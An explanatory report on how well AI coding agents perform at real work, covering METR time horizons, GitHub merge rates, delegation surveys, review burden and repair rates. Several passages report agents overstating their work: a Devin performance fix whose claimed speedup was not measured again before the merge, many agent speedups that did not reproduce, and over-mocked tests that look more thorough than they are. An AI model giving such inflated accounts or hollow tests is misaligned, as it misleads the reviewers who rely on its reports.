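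In February 2026, METR estimated Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon at 14 and a half hours and its 80% horizon at 1 hour 3 minutes. The 50% horizon was about fourteen times the 80% one, compared with between five and six times for GPT-5. METR had changed its set of tasks between the two estimates, which may account for some of the difference. Commenters on a forum post also titled *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the two horizons used to grow in step, but the 80% one has lately grown more slowly. One explanation they offer is that noise has inflated the recent 50% figures, and one commenter says some METR staff suspect this too.

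### Whose hours?

The horizon also depends on who did the timed work. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the people METR timed were slow, and that the horizons are therefore too long. METR recruited them mainly through its staff's professional contacts, paid them by the hour with bonuses for speed, and gave them code they had never seen. Witkin reports that in a small comparison on METR's own codebase, METR's engineers finished the same issues 5 to 18 times faster than the outsiders. If that ratio held for long tasks, which nobody has shown, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to between 40 minutes and two and a half hours of work for someone who knows the code.

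The engineer in the Chicago case needed three hours to find the fault, partly because half of it was in another team's program. Someone who knew neither program might have needed days. An agent also starts without knowing the code, so the outsider's time is a fair measure of how hard the agent's task was. But a company with an established team saves only the time its own engineer would have spent.

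Other errors make the horizons too short. METR's estimates of human time leave out people who tried a task and failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Counting those failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, according to *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026). In the same reanalysis, a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people raised or lowered the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

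Witkin also doubts the trend. If experts would cut the time for long tasks by more than for short ones, the real curve is flatter than METR's. ErnestScribbler concedes a similar point, because METR may have assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, and the public data can't show whether it did. Still, the growth METR reports looks much more reliable than its estimates of how many hours of work agents can handle.

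Each doubling in the length of task AI can finish does not reflect the same gain in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Beyond half an hour, difficulty rises steadily with length. So part of the increase from Opus 3's four minutes to Sonnet 3.7's hour and a half required little improvement in ability, but the increases since then required more.

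### What the tests leave out

METR's original paper lists five ways its tasks differ from real ones. A computer can score every task, and the agent doesn't have to deal with anyone else. Few tasks limit the agent's resources, and few punish a single mistake. The environment changes only when the agent changes it.

The Chicago repair meets almost none of these conditions. The email team had changed its program a week earlier, the right fix depended on an agreement with them, and a careless edit to the old date field would have broken the accounts. METR also scored its tasks for this kind of messiness. None of the models in the original paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Those models are now very old, so the figure is little guide to how today's agents would do, but it does show that tidy tasks helped the models.

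Coding tests are tidy in large part because their instructions are clear. OpenAI traces many of the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro to bug reports that were originally part of long exchanges between people. Without the rest of the conversation, a report may omit something the tests require. The auditors had to count such tasks as defective, but incomplete reports are ordinary at work, and engineers ask for the missing information.

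The tests also stop once the code works, so they don't measure how easily someone could add a feature a year later or keep the code running through several changes of database. The closest evidence on this is the maintainers' complaints about code quality, since coding conventions exist largely to help whoever edits the code next.

The way agents are trained is another reason to expect them to look better in tests than at work. Much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best on tasks where a computer can check the answer, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) points out, and benchmarks need the same kind of task.

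### Whole programs and open-ended work

A project's size alone is no longer much of an obstacle for coding agents. In a note on measuring productivity, METR says that agents can independently complete some software projects that take days to weeks, and cites MirrorCode, an Epoch AI benchmark in which the agent has to reproduce an existing piece of software. METR adds that such projects don't necessarily represent software engineering in general. An agent can learn most of what the copy should do from the existing program, whereas somebody building a new booking system would first have to find out, for example, whether hotels want arrival dates to include a time.

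Agents have done worse on open-ended tasks. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

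In November 2026, Epoch AI ran a similar test, giving six models real tasks its own staff had done and comparing the results with what it expects of an employee. Hong reports that none met that standard, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch AI's capability index. Most of the tasks were research, so the result doesn't settle how well agents can program.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's models also do less well on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original suite. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, horizons inferred from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's. These multiples are uncertain because he estimated the benchmark horizons from Epoch AI's general index, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone.

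## Which coding tasks engineers hand over, and how they turn out

Engineers most readily hand over boilerplate, documentation, small bug fixes and mechanical cleanup, and they keep most of what agents produce for these tasks. Agents have done worse at speeding up slow programs and changing large old systems. How easily someone can check the result seems to matter at least as much as the kind of task. Most of the detailed evidence dates from 2025, and engineers have since given newer models harder work.

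### Merge rates on GitHub

The best public record of coding agents at work is AIDev, a dataset of pull requests they opened on GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. By October 2025 it held 2.7 million pull requests. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 7,156 of them, which five agents had opened in fairly popular projects between December 2024 and July 2025. Maintainers merged 69% of this sample.

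Between August and October 2025, Huang and colleagues watched 13 experienced developers use agents and surveyed another 99. They counted how many respondents called each kind of task suitable or unsuitable for an agent. They recruited these developers through AI projects on GitHub, so the respondents probably liked agents more than most developers do.

The table shows the merge rates from the pull requests beside the counts from the survey. The categories match only roughly.

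| Kind of work | Share merged | Developers saying suitable / unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Routine upkeep ("chores") | 84% | no count |
| Boilerplate and scaffolding | no figure | 25 / 0 |
| Documentation | 82% | 20 / 0 |
| Refactoring | 71% | 18 / 3 |
| New features | 66% | 27 / 2 for new code in general |
| Bug fixes | 66% | 12 / 8 for debugging in general |
| Tests | 62% | 19 / 2 |
| Performance | 55% | 3 / 9 |
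| Existing or old code | no figure | 3 / 17 |

The ranking doesn't hold everywhere. In Android projects, maintainers accepted translations, interface changes and bug fixes more often than features and refactoring, but acceptance rates in iOS projects differed little between tasks, according to *On the Adoption of AI Coding Agents in Open-source Android and iOS* (2026). *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that merge rates for different tasks become more alike as a project matures.

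### Why a merge is only a rough guide to quality

Maintainers usually merge people's pull requests more often than agents'. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports acceptance rates of 91.0% for people and 83.8% for Claude Code. But the gap depends heavily on which projects researchers compare.

*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) compares pull requests for infrastructure code, the files that describe a company's servers and networks so that software can set them up. Within the same project, the merge rate was 4 points lower than people's when someone had used an agent without disclosing it, and 10 points lower when the agent was openly labelled. The overall rates are misleading because they don't account for differences between projects. Maintainers merged 87.4% of pull requests with undisclosed agent use and 78.9% of people's, presumably because people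 use agents most in projects that merge nearly everything.

*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests from their user's own account, and that the user who asked for a change usually merges it. Most pull requests by agents have no recorded human review. Pinna and colleagues kept only those that had drawn a review or comment from someone other than their creator, so their acceptance rates describe that minority. Choices like this can change the result a lot. Pinna and colleagues give GitHub Copilot an acceptance rate of 68%, while *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) gives it 45%.

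Rejections are also hard to interpret, because many don't clearly show that the agent failed. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports a manual review of 600 rejected pull requests. In 38% of them, no human reviewer had meaningfully engaged with the change. Another 31% failed for reasons to do with the pull request itself, such as duplicating work in another one. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a study by Peralta and colleagues that found a clear failure by the agent in only 35.7% of rejections. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) describes 23 rejected bug fixes for which the agent's own service had failed, sometimes because the user had reached a request limit.

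What happens after the merge is a better test, but studies have found different results. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 3.7% of agents' merged pull requests had a fault corrected within 30 days, compared with 2.3% of people's. In projects with merges from both, the odds of a correction were 1.6 times as high for agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) counted how often maintainers undid a merge entirely within 90 days. They undid Codex's merges about half as often as people's and Devin's about 1.3 times as often, while the other three agents did not differ clearly from people. A small fault is more likely to be fixed than to get the whole merge undone, so the two results could both be right. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) warns that such comparisons also depend on how long researchers follow the code and how they identify who changed it.

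### Boilerplate, documentation and tests

Boilerplate suits agents because they have a pattern to follow, and mistakes in it often show up as soon as the program runs. In the invented Chicago repair, an agent could safely write the few lines that add a plain-date field to the database. Agents do worse when they don't notice what a project already has. One of Huang and colleagues' respondents complained that agents often wrote custom code for functions that core libraries already provided. Correct scaffolding can also be unwanted. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* includes rejected pull requests that contained only setup or scaffolding and did nothing for users.

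All five agents did well on documentation, with merge rates of at least 79%, though Pinna and colleagues point out that maintainers may review it less strictly than code. A false sentence in a manual doesn't make any test fail, so someone has to read it. That reading can easily take longer than the writing, as one Microsoft developer's experience suggests. The developer drafted a 90-page document with AI in 20 minutes but needed two days to finish it, including review. The same job used to take two weeks. This example comes from *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 331 answers from Microsoft developers who were asked in August 2026 what AI now lets them do.

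Developers praise agents for writing tests, but maintainers merged 62% of the agents' pull requests that were mainly about tests, a relatively low share. One reason for the mismatch may be that many tests arrive with the code they check, in pull requests that AIDev classifies as features or fixes, so the 62% leaves them out. The merge rate for test pull requests ranged from 33% for Claude Code to 78% for Cursor, though both figures come from small samples.

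Agents' tests can also look more thorough than they are. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 36% of agents' changes to tests added mocks, compared with 26% of other changes to tests. A mock is a simple stand-in for another part of the system, and a test that uses one proves little if the real part behaves differently. Suppose an agent tests the Chicago fix with a mock email program that prints whatever date it receives. The test will pass, but if the real email program converts the date to local time, guests in Chicago will still arrive a day early. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) adds that a pull request can increase the amount of code under test and still leave tests that are hard to maintain.

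### Bugs, refactoring and new features

Agents fix bugs most reliably when someone has already located the fault. One developer told Huang and colleagues that an agent was "highly effective" when given a specific failing test. Opinions on using agents for simple debugging were mostly favourable, with 12 for and 3 against, but opinions on debugging in general were almost evenly split. Some developers said agents got stuck in loops or caused more problems than they solved.

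Merge rates also differed more between agents for bug fixes than for most other work. In mid-2025 maintainers merged 83% of Codex's fixes, 80% of Cursor's and 46% of Devin's. That range is wider than the gap in merge rates between chores and performance work across all agents. But people may have given Devin harder bugs or used it in stricter projects.

Large batches of similar bugs have since become a promising use. Anthropic says that in April 2026 Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that cut one class of API errors (failures when one program calls another) by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. The company presents this as work that would not otherwise have happened, so it didn't save anyone four years. Unlike many bug hunts, this one had an error count that showed whether the fixes were working.

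Developers prefer to give agents the refactoring that takes little judgment. In the 2025 survey, they favoured agents by 14 to 0 for simple cleanup but opposed them by 4 to 1 for complex refactoring or improving a program's architecture. One developer avoided using agents for changes that had to be coordinated across several codebases. Of the 171 agent users in Ververs and colleagues' 2026 survey, 78% said mechanical refactoring should be mainly or only the agent's job, but 74% wanted a person to decide when and why to refactor.

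Migrations, which move a program from one underlying tool to another, can go very well. One developer in the observational study used agents to move a project to React, a toolkit for building web pages, in three days. He thought it would have taken him two weeks alone, and he didn't think anyone had found a bug since. Huang and colleagues suspect the migration went well partly because React is so common and because the agents could see from the old code what the new code should do. If the booking company's accounting reports had to move to the plain-date field, the agent could likewise compare its reports with the old ones.

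New features offer no such comparison, because the right behavior may not be written down anywhere. Huang and colleagues found that developers favored agents by 28 to 2 for following a well-defined plan, but opposed them by 15 to 2 for business logic and other work that needs knowledge of the field. For example, an agent can quickly write a hotel's cancellation rules even if nobody has decided whether a guest who cancels at 11 p.m. hotel time pays for the night. According to Qi and colleagues' summary, Wang and Yang found that maintainers rejected AI-generated pull requests more often for incomplete implementation and inadequate testing.

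Even so, engineers have been handing over more features. At Anthropic, the share of Claude Code sessions that built new features rose from 14% in February 2025 to 37% in August. A Microsoft developer wrote in 2026 that they could complete two fairly comprehensive pull requests in a day, when even a simple feature used to take one or two days.

### Performance work and old systems

To show that a fix made a program faster, someone has to time the old and new versions repeatedly under the same conditions. Ordinary tests only show that the program still works. Qi and colleagues examined 1,262 performance fixes that agents wrote up to October 2025 and found that maintainers had merged 57% of those they had reached a decision on.

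One of these fixes was for Cal.com, a scheduling program. The agent, Devin, reported that it had cut the time for finding free slots from about six seconds to 70 milliseconds, and it added a test with a two-second limit. One maintainer suggested a stricter limit and another approved the change. The change was merged 1.1 hours after Devin submitted it, and by then nobody had reported repeating the measurement.

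So Qi and colleagues ran 30 merged fixes themselves. Of these, 18 delivered the improvement the agent had reported, 3 delivered a smaller one, and 9 brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Worse, 14 of the 30 changed what the program did on inputs that the tests didn't cover. In a rougher trial of 23 rejected fixes, the researchers reproduced the promised speedup in only 6.

The maintainers were far more likely to merge a fix from an agent whose work they had merged before. An agent's acceptance rate rose from roughly a third to 70% once it had a strong record in the project. Maintainers were no more likely to merge a fix that came with tests than one without.

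The agents of 2025 were also weak at optimization itself, solving under 5% of 102 tasks on one benchmark from that year. Claude's 52-fold speedup on Anthropic's training code suggests that agents have since become much better at it. But that exercise had automatic timing and checks, which ordinary projects often lack. Without them, a better model could still submit fixes that do nothing.

There are no merge rates for large old systems, because AIDev doesn't sort pull requests by the age of the code. The developers in Huang and colleagues' survey were negative about using agents on these systems, by 17 to 3. Old code tends to contain decisions whose reasons nobody wrote down.

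Agents have since become useful for reading such code. One Microsoft developer said in 2026 that they could start work on a new codebase within 30 minutes, when getting acquainted with one used to take days. Another rewrites old functions as a side project, which used to require dedicated time. In the survey by Ververs and colleagues, 70% of agent users would mainly leave tracing how code runs and summarizing it to the agent, but only 19% would do the same for understanding an unfamiliar codebase or the field it serves. These opinions and anecdotes don't show how often an agent can safely make a large change to a twenty-year-old system.

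### How much Anthropic's staff hand over

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 for *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they reported using Claude in 59% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20% of their work. They usually worked back and forth with Claude and checked what it produced, especially where mistakes would matter.

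They also estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done without it. This extra work included interactive dashboards, documentation, tests, fixes for small annoyances and experiments that weren't worth doing by hand. So the 59% can't be read as the share of their old job that Claude had taken over, since some of that work was new.

These figures are rough. The answers weren't anonymous, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. Some people took "fully delegate" to mean no checking at all, while others allowed a light check. In Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the study's questionnaire, a matching question about the year ahead had five answer bands, each 20 percentage points wide. If the question about the present used the same bands, the lowest possible answer was "0 to 20%", which covered both people who could hand over nothing and people who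 could hand over a fifth of their work.

The study also predates several generations of models. The best ones available to staff that August were Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, rose from about 26% of sessions to 76% in the six months to May 2026.

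That is a very large improvement, but the 76% success rate covers only the problems engineers chose to bring to Claude. They kept others for themselves, so the rate doesn't measure how much of the job Claude can do. The mix of problems also changes as engineers grow more ambitious, which can raise or lower the rate. A Claude model judged the sessions and counted one as successful if the agent had clearly done what the user wanted without needing corrections. If a user tried the date fix on a hotel in London, was satisfied and closed the session, the model would probably count it as a success.

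Anthropic asked about 9,700 Claude users in many kinds of work how many of their tasks AI could handle, and The Decoder reports the answers in *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*. About 33% said 30 to 60% of their tasks, 14% said 60 to 90%, and 4% said all of them. The headline slightly overstates the result, because its half of users includes people who answered as low as 30%.

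### What makes a task safe to hand over

In the 2025 interviews, Anthropic's engineers kept returning to a few conditions, and the results from GitHub mostly fit them.

The result should be easy to check. One engineer found Claude "absolutely amazing" wherever checking takes little effort compared with creating. The fix for the Chicago emails meets this condition, since anyone can book a room in a Chicago test hotel and look at the date. A fix that is supposed to make the booking search 20% faster is harder to check, because somebody has to set up a fair comparison and run it many times. Performance work has gone badly in ordinary projects, as this condition would suggest.

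A task handed to an agent should be self-contained. Adding a button that exports a hotel's bookings affects little other code, and an agent can build and test it in one place. Deleting the old date field is a smaller edit, perhaps one line, but it would break the accounts. The React migration was far larger than either and went well, so a task's size is a poor guide to whether to hand it over.

Tasks are better suited to an agent when mistakes would do little harm. In a survey of agent users by Ververs and colleagues, 84% would leave throwaway prototypes mainly to the agent, the highest share for any task listed. A one-off script that counts how many guests got the wrong email is also low-risk, since a slightly wrong count does little harm. A program that refunds those guests' cards is riskier, even if the code is just as simple. A security engineer at Anthropic described one of Claude's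 proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", meaning that only an experienced person would have seen the problem.

The task should require little knowledge that nobody has written down. One Anthropic engineer called the agent's lack of such knowledge the cold start problem. The engineer knew a great deal about how the team's code worked and could often finish a task sooner than explain it. The agreement over the accounting reports is this kind of knowledge, and writing it into the instructions is part of the work.

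These conditions come from engineers' own explanations of what they hand over, but other factors also affect their choices. Engineers also handed over work that bored them. On average, 44% of the work they did with Claude was work they wouldn't have enjoyed. One engineer didn't use Claude for anything that would take less than ten minutes.

In 2026, a routine upgrade at Anthropic started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines, and Claude tried one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging option that caused the crash. It then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two or three days. The task didn't meet several of the conditions, since the stakes were high, the problem was spread over a large system, and Claude started with almost no context. But each guess was easy to test, because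 a job either crashed or didn't. One success that a company chose to publish can't prove much, but it suggests that newer models depend less on the other conditions than on having some way to check their work.

### What practitioners say about it

Developers who use agents heavily still tend to make the decisions themselves. Ververs and colleagues studied what four well-known programmers, Mitchell Hashimoto, Armin Ronacher, Peter Steinberger and Simon Willison, wrote about their methods in 2025. All four gave much of the coding to agents but chose the architecture themselves and kept full responsibility for the result. Willison insisted on proving that code worked before he delivered it, while Steinberger oversaw the architecture and checked the rest selectively.

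By late 2026, a wider group of agent users was sharing with the agent two jobs that the four had kept for themselves: judging what information a task needs and splitting work into pieces that a person can review. Two-thirds wanted the agent to do most of the implementing and testing, but 86% still thought a person should make the final decision that a change is ready to ship. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy changed emphasis in the same period. In February 2025 he described "vibe coding", in which the user forgets that the code exists. A year later, as Choudhuri and colleagues recount, he was writing about "agentic engineering", in which people direct and oversee agents.

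Many accounts from 2026 are enthusiastic. One Anthropic employee said they had not written any code for about five months. A Microsoft developer reported that AI wrote more than 90% of the team's code, with the people acting as "a protective layer". Another said that because trying things had become easier, they could test three or four approaches before choosing one. These people work for companies that sell AI, and the Microsoft developers were asked only what AI had made possible, which encouraged positive answers.

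Others were more critical, sometimes within the same companies. In the survey by Ververs and colleagues, 91% of agent users said AI made them more productive, yet 30% also thought AI coding tools were overhyped. One Microsoft developer complained that an agent "sort of just stops" and can't reliably detect when the job is done. Anthropic's staff disagree about how good Claude's code is, though many think it was worse than their own in late 2025 and about equal by May 2026. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks for no reason they can understand, and added, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

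## Reviewing and repairing generated code

An agent can write a change in minutes, but someone still has to check that it is correct, which requires understanding code they didn't write. Checking uses up some of the time that agents save, and sometimes all of it. Most developers who use agents say they still save time overall. In open-source projects, merged code from agents has needed repair about as often as merged code from people, though results vary a lot between tools and projects.

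### Why faster writing means more checking

An engineer who writes code by hand has to decide what each line should do, so she knows the code by the time she finishes. If an agent writes it, she has to work out those decisions by reading, so even small edits take longer. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports that one developer who wanted to change something as small as a font size in an agent's code first spent "quite a bit of time" understanding it.

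Code review has always had this difficulty because the reviewer isn't the author, but the author of handwritten code can usually answer questions about it. In the invented Chicago repair, a colleague asked what would happen to old bookings. If the engineer had accepted an agent's code without checking it, she would have had to read it before she could answer.

Some mistakes are also much harder to find than others. If a new button crashes the program, the first person to click it finds out. If a booking program puts the wrong date in a confirmation email, the mistake can go unnoticed until a guest arrives a day early. Beginners' mistakes often come in clumsy code, which makes reviewers more careful. Agents can write incorrect code just as neatly as correct code, so reviewers get less warning.

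Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that after asking an agent to fix one thing, they had to check the whole change again in case the agent had altered something else.

### When checking uses up the time saved

Suppose the booking company wants a button that exports a month's bookings to a spreadsheet. Writing the code and tests by hand would take an engineer three hours. With an agent, she spends one hour instructing and steering it, so she saves two hours of writing. (These numbers are again invented.)

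She then spends half an hour reading the agent's code, which she wouldn't have needed to do with her own. Her colleague's review takes a quarter of an hour longer than usual, because the change is longer and she can't explain all of it. That leaves an hour and a quarter of the original two hours.

What happens to the rest depends on repairs after the merge. Her own code would sometimes need repairs too, so only the extra ones count:

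hours saved = 2 − 0.75 − (extra chance of a repair × hours per repair)

The company breaks even when the part in brackets reaches 1.25 hours.

| Fault in the export | Hours to find and repair | Extra chance at which the saving disappears |
|---|---|---|
| It crashes when anyone clicks the button | 0.5 | never, even if every change has this fault |
| It leaves out cancelled bookings for some hotels | 2.5 | 50% |
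| It shows dates a day early for American hotels | 10 | 12.5% |

The last row uses the ten hours of staff time that the Chicago repair took. If one extra change in eight had a fault that took this long to repair, the agent would save no staff time.

More rounds of correction lower the threshold quickly. If the engineer sends the code back to the agent twice and spends half an hour rereading it each time, the time saved falls by another hour. One extra ten-hour repair in every forty changes is then enough to cancel the remaining savings. An hour of review is not unusual. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites research showing that developers at Google spend about 60 minutes on average seeing a change through from submission to merge.

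Before any repairs or rereading, the agent has saved the engineer an hour and a half, while her colleague has lost a quarter of an hour. A survey limited to agent users' reports of their own time will miss his loss.

### What cost time at JetBrains

JetBrains asked its staff what agents had cost them as well as what they had saved. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, analysed the answers in a case study published in November. Technical staff gave 67 usable answers about what had cost them time:

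- wrong, plausible but wrong, or poor output, 49%
- trouble with the tooling, such as logins, outages and usage limits, 24%
- prompting and steering, 21%
- verifying the output, 18%

Some answers included more than one complaint, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Only about 12 answers mentioned verification, but this probably understates how common it is, because people usually have to check output to discover that it is wrong. The shares count complaints rather than hours, so they can't be used directly in the break-even formula. One respondent did describe reaching "a point where time spent on prompting and reviewing exceeds the time savings".

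In 91% of the evaluations, technical staff said the agent had saved them time that week. The median saving was 10 hours. Those who complained about poor output reported roughly the same saving as everyone else. But these are people's own estimates, which can be badly wrong, and JetBrains makes AI coding tools.

Of the technical staff who used agents, 31% said agents had raised their mental load and 51% said agents had lowered it. These ratings were almost unrelated to the hours people reported saving. One person wrote, "I do more, but my brain gets much more tired."

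Some of this work fell on other people. Of 299 employees who answered a question about it, 55% had handled material from colleagues that they suspected AI had written, which took them a mean of 1.6 hours a week. Among team leads the share was 73%, compared with 50% among others. The question covered any kind of material, not just code, and some of the suspicions may have been wrong.

The case study was mainly about spending on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Companies usually pay for agents by the token. Agarwal and colleagues compared 404 engineers' token use over five weeks with their commits, the saved changes that make up a codebase's history. In weeks when an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual, they made only about 10% more commits. Up to two-fifths of token use didn't vary with the week's commits.

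Some of those tokens surely went to failed attempts. But engineers also used agents for research, planning and data analysis, which may never lead to a commit. The token count doesn't separate useful work from waste, so a company can't work out its repair costs from its AI bill.

### How developers check agents' work

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent wrote any code. They limited what it could touch, worked out a plan with it, and split large jobs into small pieces that changed few files and could be tested separately. They rarely watched the agent work, probably because each piece was small enough to review once it was finished.

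How closely developers read generated code depended on the system. In established production code, where a change can break other parts of the product, one developer sometimes reviewed an agent's work more strictly than a person's. Another said they read and approved "every single line" because colleagues making decisions relied on them to know how the code worked. A third was happy to let the agent "run wild" for a demonstration that nobody would build on.

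Close reading takes a long time, so many developers used shortcuts. They checked the plan and assumed that the agent had followed it, read the test results instead of the code, or skimmed the agent's summary. Any of these shortcuts can let a fault through. For example, tests that only use London hotels would miss a fault that only affects hotels elsewhere. Developers also relied heavily on agents in areas they knew little about. One shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said they had read every line and the lines "looked legit".

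These interviews took place before agents could work for days at a time. Dhanorkar and colleagues warn that longer and more complex tasks may need different kinds of oversight. A developer who gives an agent a week's work as a single task loses most of the benefit of checking it a little at a time.

Even on short tasks, people seem to be less active when they move from an assistant to an agent. In *From Assistants to Agents*, Appelt and Glauben (2026) gave 24 developers tasks in an existing codebase that was new to them. With GitHub Copilot's agent, participants shifted from working with the tool to passively supervising it. They took 62% less time on average than with Copilot's question-and-answer assistant, but their code was not significantly more correct. The experiment was small, so it could easily have missed a modest change in correctness.

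### Whether reviews have become less careful

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed the 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026, a period in which management set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the average reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review.

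The company coped mostly by automating review. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which human reviewers left a written comment fell from 39% to 21%, while the share they approved without comment stayed at about half.

Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer than comparable ones to get from the first human review to the merge. They went through no more rounds of revision, so rework doesn't seem to explain the delay. Review times were also longer in data from other companies.

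Lighter review did not lead to an obvious rise in faults. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their measures would miss faults that nobody had fixed yet and code that had become harder to maintain.

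However, agents may not be why reviewers have become more lenient. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) compared the habits of 669 developers in 103 open-source projects before and after they started working with agents. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did those of 228 developers in projects with no agent activity.

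Pull request descriptions became 77% longer, which was the clearest change that seemed to come with agents. Testing also improved a little. Longer descriptions could help reviewers or just give them more to read.

Researchers identify agents by the traces they leave in public records, so developers in the comparison projects may have been using AI privately. Awan's result therefore doesn't rule out some effect of AI on reviewing in general, but it does suggest that if reviews are thinner at a company that has adopted agents, this is weak evidence that agents are the cause.

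### How often merged code needs repair

*Not All Agents Are Equal* counted how often maintainers undid merges and looked for suspicious security patterns, such as passwords written directly into the code. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) counted undone changes, or reverts, in a census of public projects. The table shows these results alongside Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' correction rates.

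| What researchers counted | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests followed by a revert within 90 days (*Not All Agents Are Equal*) | from 6.1% (Codex) to 14.5% (Devin) | 11.5% |
| Reverted commits (*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*) | 1.1% (Claude Code) | about 1.6% |
| Pull requests with a suspicious security pattern (*Not All Agents Are Equal*) | 2.9% | 4.6% |
| Merged pull requests with a fault corrected within 30 days (Takerngsaksiri and colleagues) | 3.7% | 2.3% |

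The two revert rates for people differ by a factor of seven. One reason may be that *Not All Agents Are Equal* searched later commits to each pull request's most-changed file for messages that mentioned a revert, which could include reverts of other changes to that file. The comparison between agents and people may still be fair, but 11.5% probably overstates how often work was undone. Results also vary by agent in the census, where maintainers reverted commits by another agent, OpenHands, 34% more often than people's.

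At ten hours each, an extra 1.4 repairs per hundred changes add about eight minutes of work per change, compared with the 45 minutes the engineer and her colleague spent on extra reading in the spreadsheet example. Unless many faults take longer than a month to surface, most of the extra work comes before the merge.

Security is harder to judge. A text search found suspicious patterns in 9.5% of Claude Code's pull requests, about twice the rate for people, but Claude Code's typical pull request was also more than nine times as long. The suspicious patterns may not be exploitable flaws.

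Studies that look only at AI-generated code report higher rates. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites one in which 45% of samples failed security tests, and newer and larger models did no better. It cites another in which 12.1% of 7,703 AI-attributed files from public projects contained a known type of weakness. Without a matching rate for people, neither number shows that AI-generated code is less secure. Rabbi and Turzo (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, studied 675 pull requests and found that a few kinds of weakness kept recurring, which makes them easier to screen for. These included injection flaws, which let an attacker pass off commands as ordinary data.

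Results from general code checkers are also mixed. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), checkers flagged 55% of people's Python samples and 62% of those by the model Qwen. But samples by ChatGPT and a DeepSeek model had fewer flagged problems in total than people's did. Many of the flagged problems wouldn't make a program give the wrong answer, because these checkers also flag structural issues, such as a class with too few functions.

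Worries about later rework began with industry reports by GitClear, which suggested that developers revise AI-assisted code more often. More careful studies have since disagreed, and *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* shows that differences in method could easily produce such disagreement. It followed 854,139 lines of merged code and compared agents with people in 88 ways. Code from agents that developers supervise, mostly Copilot, tended to go unchanged for longer than people's code. Devin's code could appear longer-lasting, shorter-lasting or no different, depending on the method, and a single pull request contained 42% of its lines.

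Whether agents' or people's code was changed more depended on the project. In one project, developers later changed 17% of the lines agents wrote and 93% of the lines people wrote. In another, they changed 73% of the agents' lines and 1% of people's, though agents had written only 30 lines in that project. Code that stays unchanged isn't necessarily good, since people may leave it alone because nobody uses it or because they are afraid to change it.

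Bug fixes made up about a quarter of later changes to code, whether an agent or a person had written it. People made 88% of the later commits to agents' code, so they still did most of the upkeep. Some of those people may have used an agent without leaving a trace.

None of these revert and survival figures shows how often agents rewrite functions that already exist, which developers have complained about. For example, an agent may write a function for converting dates without noticing that the booking program already has one. Both may work for years, until someone corrects one and forgets the other.

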